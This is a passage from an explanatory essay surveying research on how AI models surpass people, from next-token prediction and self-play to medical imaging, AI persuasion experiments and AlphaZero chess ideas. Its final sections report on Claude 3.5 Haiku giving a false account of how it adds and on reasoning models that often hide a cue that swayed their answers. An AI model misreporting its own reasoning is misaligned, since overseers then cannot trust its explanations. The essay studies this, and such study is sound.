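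*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* gives as its second example a medical report that breaks off just before a blood test result. The doctor only had to copy the result down, but the model has to predict it from the patient's symptoms. Another essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, uses lists that give the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A person can easily choose 83 and 89, multiply them, and write down 7,387 first. A model that reads the list in order has to factor 7,387 to predict what comes next.

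These examples establish that the prediction task can reward abilities beyond those of humans, but a model won't necessarily learn everything the task rewards. Training would reward a model for factoring 600-digit numbers, for example, but that doesn't give it a practical way to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that training on human text can in principle produce a model that surpasses people, but they leave open whether present methods are good enough. They have since added that AI systems are beginning to do new mathematics.

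Brahe's planets also illustrate Cunningham's fourth mechanism, priors, which are the assumptions a learner makes before it sees the data. A learner that expects cycles may find one that others have missed. Research going back to the 1950s found that simple statistical formulas could beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few pieces of information. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people because of better priors.

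Such an advantage might be hard to notice. A model may answer as people would when asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but if it is asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may instead predict the actual observation more accurately than people could.

Researchers have since tried a version of the Brahe example. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when the researchers tested what it had learned about forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity. A model can evidently predict a planet's next position without learning the physical law behind it.

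In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the model received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise in training so that small errors did not build up. Their model then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to calculate forces, as Newton had.

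The right priors can therefore greatly affect what a model learns. But Liu and colleagues chose these changes already knowing the law they hoped to find, so the result is not evidence that a language model would find an unknown law by itself.

### People and models at predicting the next word

People are much worse than language models at predicting the next piece of text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess successive tokens in passages from the web. The people were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by later standards, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

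The participants were unfamiliar with tokens, which may have lowered their scores. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

A model learns to give a probability to every possible token, not just to guess the most likely one. Researchers measure how well it does this by its perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people two tokens at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real next token. The estimated human perplexity was higher, and therefore worse, than that of GPT-2 models. The researchers caution that people are bad at giving precise probabilities and that some participants found the scoring confusing.

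GPT-2 was nevertheless a much worse writer than most people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing requires only one sensible continuation, while prediction requires weighing every plausible one. Some predictions also depend on more knowledge than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that models may have outperformed people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-word predictor may still be bad at planning. The experiment supports the claim that human ability does not limit how well models can predict text, but better prediction does not make a model better at the tasks people care about.

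### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Cunningham's fifth mechanism is tacit knowledge. Many people can tell that a picture is beautiful or a speech is persuasive, but can't produce one themselves or explain what makes it good. A model that learns to predict their judgements can search for the work they would judge best.

Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to summarise text by rewarding it for summaries that people rated highly. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. But the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters were told to look for, so the model may have won partly because it was trained more directly on what the raters wanted.

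A model trained on human ratings can learn to produce better work than the raters could, as long as they can recognise that it is better. Ratings alone don't train it to improve in ways the raters can't see. Practice on tasks with an automatic check removes that limit too.

### Practice

The clearest early examples come from board games. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games, so critics could object that it was only applying human ideas more consistently. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and surpassed the best players after three days, according to Yudkowsky and Soares. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed the chess engine Stockfish.

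AlphaZero started with only the rules and played against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. Training then adjusted its weights to favour the moves the search ranked highest and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved program played the next games, so its opponent improved as well.

A model trained to imitate human players loses reward whenever it chooses a different move, even a better one. Self-play rewards the better move because it wins more games, so human performance doesn't limit how well the program can learn to play.

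Language models can also learn from practice on a single problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) continued training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, while it worked on a problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts, which a program scored. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make the best attempts more likely, and later rounds could start from the best solutions so far. A full run cost about $500.

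Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but someone looking for a record needs only one excellent result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise, for each starting point,

log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how strongly training favours the highest scores. Suppose one strategy always scores 10, and another scores 20 a tenth of the time and zero otherwise. The second has an average of only 2. But with β = 1, the formula gives 10 for the first strategy and about 17.7 for the second, so training favours the risky strategy.

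The results included several that beat the best known human ones:

| Task | Better result is | Best human result | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (mathematics) | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Program for an A100 graphics processor | lower | 4,531 microseconds | 2,198 microseconds |
| Program for an H100 graphics processor | lower | 1,371 microseconds | 1,161 microseconds |
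| Past AtCoder optimisation contest | higher | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (biology) | higher | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The margins vary greatly. The model's program for the A100 was about twice as fast as the best human one, but its lead in the AtCoder contest was only about 0.01%. The human contestants also had a deadline and could not make 25,600 scored attempts.

These results came partly from practice and partly from the model making many attempts and building on its earlier solutions. On the graphics-processor task, the model made the same number of attempts in each round and they still improved from round to round, so the gains did not come just from sampling more. But the comparison between rounds doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of better starting points.

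Some researchers think that further progress will depend on learning from experience. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge available from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025). Sutton compared language models unfavourably with a baby exploring its toys, because the baby generates new knowledge through experience (reported in NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025).

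The results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues partly answer Sutton, since their model did learn from its own attempts. But it learned to solve one problem, with its attempts scored automatically, which is much narrower than what a baby does.

### Beating the best person on every question

One objection to explanations based on learning from many people is that averaging can explain how a model beats typical people, but not how it beats whoever does best on each question (Cunningham's super-strong grade). A majority vote can only choose an answer that somebody gave, so it can't be right when everyone is wrong.

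An average of numerical answers can be closer to the truth than any individual answer, but not reliably. Suppose two people's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of their answers has a mean squared error of 0.5, while always picking the closer of the two answers would reduce it to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36.

The other mechanisms differ in how far they can take a model:

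| Mechanism | Highest grade it can reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Strong | It removes random errors but adds no new information |
| Specialisation | Strong, or a tie at super-strong | At best, the model matches the right specialist on every question |
| Interpolation | Super-strong | The model can combine facts that no one person has |
| Priors | Super-strong | The model can find a pattern that everyone missed |
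| Tacit knowledge | Super-strong | The model can produce what people can only recognise |
| Practice | Super-strong | The reward depends on the result, however people would have done it |

Cunningham argues that an imitating model needs interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to reach the super-strong grade. The evidence that language models have reached it in any of these ways is weak. The best evidence here for interpolation is an experiment in an invented world, where the model got most questions wrong unless it could write out the steps. Cunningham had no clear example for priors, and the summary experiment may not have been a fair comparison. The objection is therefore a good one against models that only imitate.

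That argument is much weaker against models that also practise. In several cases, a model has now beaten the best known human result on a problem, and therefore everyone's published work on it. These cases come from tasks that are scored automatically, so they don't show that practice would have the same effect on work that people find hard to judge.

Learning from practice also depends more on imitation for language models than for programs that play board games. AlphaZero could start with random moves because even a badly played game has a result to learn from. A language model first needs pretraining on human work so that at least some of its early attempts succeed.

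## Advantages nobody has explained

Training can reward a model for using information that nobody has noticed, or a method that nobody has tried. Developers then learn that the model works before anyone knows why. The clearest examples come from medical imaging, where models have identified facts about patients that doctors did not know the images contained. These models each do one job, and the best-known examples are several years old.

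### Sex from photographs of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict facts in their records, such as age, sex and blood pressure. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease.

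The networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model's scores separate two groups. If s is the model's score for "male", then

AUC = P(s(random man) > s(random woman)).

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With an AUC of 0.97, the best cut-off classifies about 91% of people correctly, not 97%, if the two groups are the same size and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread.

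The networks predicted some traits from the photographs better than others. On UK Biobank data, their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years from guessing the average age every time. For HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, the average error was 1.39 percentage points, only slightly better than the 1.67 from guessing the average.

Poplin and colleagues compared the networks with guessing rather than with human performance, because there was no established way to predict these facts from a retinal photograph. Eye doctors had no reason to practise telling men's retinas from women's, and some might learn to do it if they saw thousands of labelled examples.

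The researchers also trained smaller networks to produce attention maps, which highlight the areas of an image that most influence a prediction. Ophthalmologists examined the maps for 100 images per prediction without knowing what the network was predicting. The maps for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure highlighted blood vessels, while those for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

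This narrows down the possible cues but does not explain the result. The cue could be the disc's size, shape or colour, or the vessels that cross it. The maps also came from weaker networks than the ones that reached 0.97, so the stronger networks may have used other cues as well.

### Race from X-rays

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) did much more to test possible explanations. They trained networks to predict from chest X-rays whether patients had described themselves as Black, White or Asian. The X-rays came from three US collections covering about 244,000 patients. The researchers treated race as a social category and knew of no reliable sign of it in medical images.

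For Black patients, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 with the main network design, and still between 0.96 and 0.98 when each network was tested on the other two collections. For Asian patients, the AUC fell further in some of these tests, to as low as 0.89. Networks trained on other kinds of image could also distinguish Black from White patients, with an AUC of 0.92 for X-rays of the neck and 0.96 for chest CT scans.

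Banerjee and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations one by one:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age, for mammograms | Predict race from these two facts alone | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Bone density | Dim the brightest parts of the X-rays and train again | 0.94 to 0.96 |
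| A feature in one part of the image | Blank out one ninth of the image and train again | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Very fine detail | Shrink the images to 160 × 160 pixels and train again | over 0.95 |

Body build, breast density and diagnoses can't account for the networks' accuracy, because the first three results are low. The networks also did not need the information the researchers had removed, since the last three results are high. Accuracy was also similar for men and women, for different age groups and for patients with no disease visible on the X-ray.

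The networks could even identify race from a small part of the X-ray. They reached an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 with any one of the three top patches, although only 0.60 with the middle patch of the bottom row. Information related to race seems to be present across most of the image.

One test filtered out large shapes and left only fine texture. Networks trained on these filtered images remained accurate even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. This is strong evidence that the networks used information that people don't see, whatever its source.

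Banerjee and colleagues think that differences in equipment or in how technicians took the images can't fully explain how the networks identified patients' race, because the networks also worked on images from other hospitals. In two of the three collections, patients of all races also had their X-rays taken in the same places and in the same way. But the researchers could not rule out a combination of many small differences.

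Many weak cues could together identify race very accurately. Under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, combining n independent and equally strong cues multiplies the distance between two groups by √n. About 55 cues, each barely better than guessing with an AUC of 0.6, would together reach 0.97. A search for a single feature that reveals race would then fail. However, the researchers directly measured too few cues to reach this accuracy. If body mass index and the diagnoses were independent, combining them would raise the AUC only to about 0.62.

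The networks can learn information about race without being trained to. The researchers took a network trained to detect disease, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. But in earlier research that Banerjee and colleagues cite, a model that graded arthritis in knee X-rays could not identify race.

Clinical experts reportedly can't recognise a patient's race from medical images. But radiologists don't normally need to know a patient's race to make a diagnosis, so they have had little reason to practise. The results on filtered images are better evidence of a real difference between people and networks than the experts' lack of skill.

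### Locating ordinary photographs

Some abilities of general-purpose models also look hard to explain at first. In 2025, users of OpenAI's o3, since superseded, found that it could often tell where a photograph was taken from ordinary scenery without famous landmarks. Some of its answers seemed to be based on very little, such as a patch of grass and sky.

People can also work out where a photo was taken. Skilled players of GeoGuessr, an online game about guessing locations from street-level images, recognise places by their road markings, plants, soil and utility poles. A model that has learned such details about thousands of regions could outperform most people through broad knowledge alone. It may also have clues besides the scenery, such as coordinates stored in the image file, web search results, or earlier messages that mention where the user lives.

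The model's chain of thought often lists visible clues, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. To show that the model uses cues that people lack, researchers would have to rule out other sources of help and compare it with expert players on new photographs. Even then, a higher score could mean only that the model knows more places.

### Persuasion

Researchers have compared people and general-purpose models on the same persuasion task and looked for the cause of the difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did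 not tell participants which kind of partner they had.

The six models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The models moved opinions about 13 points further than these control conversations did, and every group of people moved them less:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
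| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

This comparison avoids several common faults of human baselines. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. They earned more if they were more persuasive, and the best could also win £1,000.

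Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. In comparisons between conversations from the same experiment, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching and the coached group by 4.1 points. The debaters themselves improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

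People have proposed many reasons why AI might persuade better than humans. *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggested that an AI system can write many replies and choose the best, never gets tired, has no reputation to protect, and can play different roles. Others thought it might tailor its arguments to each person. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), studies have reached different conclusions about whether tailoring helps, and large earlier experiments found that the number of facts in a model's replies mattered more than tailoring or the size of the model.

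The new experiments tested a simpler explanation, that the models write much more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

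This is good evidence because the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the length and speed of the models' output. They limited both at once, so the two effects can't be separated. The limited models kept conversations going for about as many turns as the unlimited ones, so longer conversations can't explain the difference.

Longer replies leave room for more facts. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between people and AI. The number of accurate claims accounted for less of the variation, 75%, so the models were not more persuasive simply because they were right more often.

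The link between the number of claims and persuasion is weaker evidence than the test of length and speed, because nobody varied the number of claims alone. The debaters' results also suggest that something besides the number of claims matters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of roughly 4.6. The limited models used 12 claims and were no more persuasive, so the debaters must have persuaded more per claim.

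The study's results make some other explanations less likely. The models used fewer words that express strong conviction than people did, so confident language does not explain their lead. People's results did not get worse over a series of conversations, so tiredness is an unlikely cause. The models also outperformed people who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening instead of facts.

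Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to include one that matters to the listener, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

The cause is less certain for actions than for opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants rated the model higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, but they may have done so because it had convinced them. The researchers limited the length and speed of the model's replies only in the debate experiment, so they don't know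 whether the same limit would have removed its lead in fundraising.

When researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, most of the effect on opinions had gone. The AI's lead over people was 1.5 points, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The models' advantage at changing opinions therefore seems to come mainly from speed and volume, helped by a broad knowledge of facts. These would explain the advantage without any special insight into human psychology. Researchers sometimes can't explain an advantage until they change the right condition in an experiment.

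### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some advantages may depend on ideas that people don't have but could learn. AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, owes part of its strength to calculating many moves ahead. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) examines whether it also has such ideas about chess, and whether researchers can extract some of them from the network.

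A chess idea is hard to find in a network because it has no label. For any position, the network calculates thousands of numbers, which the researchers treated as one list, z. They assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in these numbers, given by another list, v. Multiplying the matching entries of v and z and adding up the results, written v · z, then measures how strongly the idea is present.

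The researchers found and tested these directions in five steps:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and selected positions where the two preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search had considered and rejected.
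3. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that distinguished the preferred line from the rejected ones. If the idea was something AlphaZero wanted to achieve, the requirement at every step was

   v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected).

If AlphaZero avoided the idea, the researchers reversed the inequality. They then checked whether another network could learn the idea. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the idea, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate ideas. Of those that remained, they kept an idea only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between top human players, which removed 27.1%.

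As an invented example of the third step, suppose a network has only three numbers for each position: (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) after the preferred move and (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) after the rejected one. The direction v = (1, 0, 0) gives 0.9 for the preferred move and 0.1 for the rejected one, so the first number may represent the idea. One pair of moves could fit by chance, so the researchers used many rejected lines and tested each idea on new positions.

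Four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, then tried to learn the remaining ideas. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
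| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then moved the bishop back to a square it could have reached immediately. A grandmaster moved the bishop straight to that square. But the advanced pawn left the opponent's king weaker. In one sequence of moves that AlphaZero calculated, this made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces four moves later. The grandmaster at first solved none of the four puzzles based on this idea, then solved two of four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's sequences.

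Other ideas, such as one that involved gaining space on the board while behind in material, were harder to teach. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people are trained to put certain principles first, such as getting the king to safety, and that AlphaZero is freer to ignore them.

The gains are encouraging, but the samples are very small. Each grandmaster attempted 12 or 16 puzzles before the lesson and the same number afterwards, so the smallest gain is a single puzzle. Together they got 13 of 52 puzzles right before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and the second set may have been easier.

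All four grandmasters received the lesson, so the study can't show whether they learned these specific ideas or just got better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. A player who notices that the answer is often a strange-looking move could improve without understanding why the move works. The grandmasters' comments suggest they understood at least some of the plans, and they described several as new or unnatural.

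Even with these limits, the study is good evidence that people can sometimes understand what a superhuman program has learned. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because researchers can inspect AlphaZero's search, compare it with a huge record of human games, and ask experts who are very good at learning from examples. All of this is harder when a frontier model answers a question about biology.

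### When the cue is an accident

Sceptics suggest that a model with an unexplained advantage may have learned an accidental cue, which predicts the right answer in the data researchers happened to collect but has nothing to do with the subject. The model could then outperform people on the test without having learned anything about the subject that they don't know.

In a study from Case Western Reserve University, Redad Mehdi and colleagues trained two neural networks to estimate how much of each of two crystal forms was present in a titanium alloy, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*. The researchers used X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters a beam of X-rays and produces a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged.

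Both networks had first trained on ordinary photographs, and one then also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers gave both the same final training on 250 real patterns, and both were accurate in conventional tests. But attention maps and tests on altered images showed that the network trained on simulations used the peaks, as a physicist would, while the other used background texture and pixel noise.

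Noise can predict an answer if it is related to how the data was collected. Suppose a laboratory measured most samples rich in one crystal form on a day when the detector was noisier. A network could learn to recognise that day's noise and get most answers right. It would fail on samples from another laboratory, or from the same laboratory after the detector was repaired.

*SPEAR* (2026), a paper on explaining such models, argues that accurate prediction is not the same as physical understanding. A researcher who misunderstands what a prediction depends on may waste months on the wrong material. Radar Digital gives no accuracy figures for the titanium study, so how closely the two networks matched is unclear. The study does show that researchers can't tell from a good score on a conventional test whether a model has found a physical signal or an accidental pattern.

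The sceptical reply affects the two medical studies differently. Poplin and colleagues trained their networks on images from both UK Biobank and EyePACS and tested them on new patients from the same two sources. If either source had a quirk linked to patients' sex, the networks could have learned it and still done well on the test. Banerjee and colleagues tested their networks at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images, so a quirk of one hospital can't explain the result, though a quirk shared by many US hospitals could.

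### Three outcomes of an investigation

Researchers who investigate an unexplained advantage may find a real signal that people missed or an accidental cue, or they may fail to find the cause. AlphaZero's chess ideas are the best example here of a real signal, because strong players could follow the reasoning and apply some of it to new positions. The first titanium network relied on an accidental cue. The second network used peaks that physicists already knew about, so it is not an example of a missed signal.

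Neither medical study found the cause. The retinal study narrowed it down to a likely region, while the X-ray study only ruled out several explanations. To show that the retinal result depends on a real signal, researchers would need to name a feature of the optic disc, measure it separately, and show that it predicts sex in people from new sources. They would also need to show that the network's accuracy falls when they remove that feature from the photographs.

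When nobody can explain a model's advantage, it may have made a discovery or it may be relying on a flaw in the data. The lack of an explanation is not evidence for either. Good results at several hospitals make an accidental cue less likely but don't identify the signal the model is using. Failure at a new hospital doesn't prove that the original cue was accidental, because different cameras or patients can also hide a real one.

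An accidental cue can still be information that people had not noticed. The first titanium network found a pattern in the noise that helped it predict the right answers. Whether that counts as outperforming people depends on the task. The network may beat an expert at predicting the labels in one laboratory's data, even though it has not learned to analyse titanium.

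## Why developers may not know how a model succeeds

The researchers who built networks to read retinal images and X-rays chose the design and the training data, yet they could not name the cue the networks used. Developers of frontier models have the same problem on a much larger scale, and often do not know how a model reached a particular answer even though they know how they made it.

### What developers know

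Developers know the model's architecture, which is the fixed plan of its calculation. Most language models use a transformer, which turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the position of a pronoun can receive information about the noun it refers to. MLP layers process the information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

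Developers can save every activation and repeat a model's whole calculation, so none of it is hidden from them. They also know what training they ran, how much computing power it took and, if they kept good logs, how many attempts came before a reported result. They can therefore usually say how much effort a result took, but it is harder to establish where the ability came from, and harder still to establish how it works.

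Developers can even predict some effects of their training data. Gan and colleagues describe "data mixing laws", which relate a model's prediction error on one kind of text to the mixture of texts in its training data. If only one share varies, the formula is

L = c + k × e^(t × r).

Here L is the error, r is the share of the training data made up of that kind of text, and c, k and t are constants that researchers estimate by training small models. If c = 1, k = 1 and t = −3 for program code, raising the share of code from 10% to 30% lowers the error from about 1.74 to 1.41. A developer can use such a formula to choose a mixture before paying for a large training run. The formula doesn't predict what the model will learn from the extra code or how it will solve a particular programming problem.

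### Nobody writes the procedure

In ordinary software, a programmer has written the steps and can usually say what each one is for. A model's steps come from a training program that repeats one small correction an enormous number of times:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L.

The term ∇L describes how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the correction. The correction reduces the error, but the formula has no term that favours methods a person could follow.

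Looking at the finished numbers doesn't help much either. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain that a single neuron, a unit that produces one activation, typically has many functions that seem unrelated. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as three pairs of activations:

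A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the first neuron's activation is −0.5, the concept could be B or C, and only the second neuron shows which. In a real model, many concepts are active at once and each involves many neurons, so nobody can identify them by examining one neuron at a time.

Developers can't yet learn much from theory about how a model succeeds. According to Gan and colleagues, this is because the largest models have trillions of weights and behave in ways that smaller models, which are easier to analyse, do not. Under a theorem proved in 1989, neural networks can represent any continuous function. Suitable weights therefore exist, but developers can't use the theorem to predict whether training will find them or what method they will carry out.

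### Nobody can read all the training data

Some developers train models on 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 95,000 years to read at five tokens a second without sleeping. To prove that this data didn't contain the answer to a test question, a developer would have to rule out exact copies, paraphrases, translations and pieces spread over several documents.

Some filters compare the meaning of documents instead of their wording, so they catch more reworded copies. But someone has to decide how similar two documents can be before the filter removes one. A strict limit would also remove textbook examples of the method, which developers want the model to learn from, while a loose one would let some reworded answers through.

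Tests on the finished model can reveal memorisation more easily than they can rule it out. Gan and colleagues describe a definition that counts a text as memorised if a much shorter prompt can make the model reproduce it. If a 20-token prompt produces a 200-token solution, most of the solution must have come from the model. (Predictable text is an exception, since a short prompt can make a model write out the numbers from 1 to 1,000.) But if the shortest prompt anyone has found is 250 tokens long, the model may still have memorised the solution, because nobody can try every possible prompt. GPT-5.2's success on one of the SWE-bench Verified tasks could have looked like skill if its chain of thought had not included details of a later version of the software.

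Unsolved problems avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody has published the answer. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) mentions OpenAI's claim that a system of 10,000 AI agents solved one of the Millennium problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, although disputes about the discovery remain. Even if the proof is correct, the training data may have contained many of the ideas behind it, so a developer could rule out a memorised proof and still not know how much of the argument was new.

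### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The easiest way to find out how a model solved a problem is to ask it, but its answer may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed this by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, did a simple sum.

Because single neurons are so hard to interpret, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable copy of the model, which they call a "replacement model" and describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained new components to imitate the MLP layers, using units called features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5".

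The researchers then trace which features activate which others to produce an answer. This gives them a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by suppressing or swapping features in that model and checking whether its answer changes as expected.

To see what the arithmetic features respond to, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, in either order, should be active for 200 of them. For 36 + 59, the researchers found two paths running side by side:

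| Stage | Path for rough size | Path for last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What it uses | One number is near 36, the other near 60 | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| What it produces | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give 95. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. If the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the correct sum, the closest number with the right last digit is always the correct one. An estimate of 89 would be too far off, because 85 would then be closer than 95. (This simplifies the last step. In the model, both paths make "95" a more likely output, and nothing explicitly compares distances.)

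The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They also traced the sum within this conversation and found the same two paths, so the model had not switched methods.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to the way it learned each skill. It learned to describe addition from people's explanations in its training text, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers. Neither process checks whether the description matches the calculation.

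The model also uses the path for the last digit when the text contains no written sum. In one example, it was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and had to predict the publication year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, which gives a last digit of 8, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This experiment is much better evidence about the mechanism than the model's own description.

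The example is limited because the model had to answer in one word. If it could write out the steps, it might use the school method, because it could predict each step from the ones already written. Two-digit addition is also far from a superhuman task. Still, anyone who trusted the model's account of how it added would have been wrong, even though addition is among the best-understood methods in mathematics. When a model solves a problem in a way no person has tried, developers have no textbook method to compare with its account.

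### Whether reasoning models mention a hint

A chain of thought might be a better guide to how a model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written to produce the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked again with a cue that pointed to a particular option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer was D. If the model switched to that option, a second model checked whether the model had written in its chain of thought that the cue influenced its answer, and merely repeating the cue did not count.

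The experiment compared three reasoning models, trained to work through problems in writing, with ordinary models of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The table gives the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledged the cue:

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
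| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
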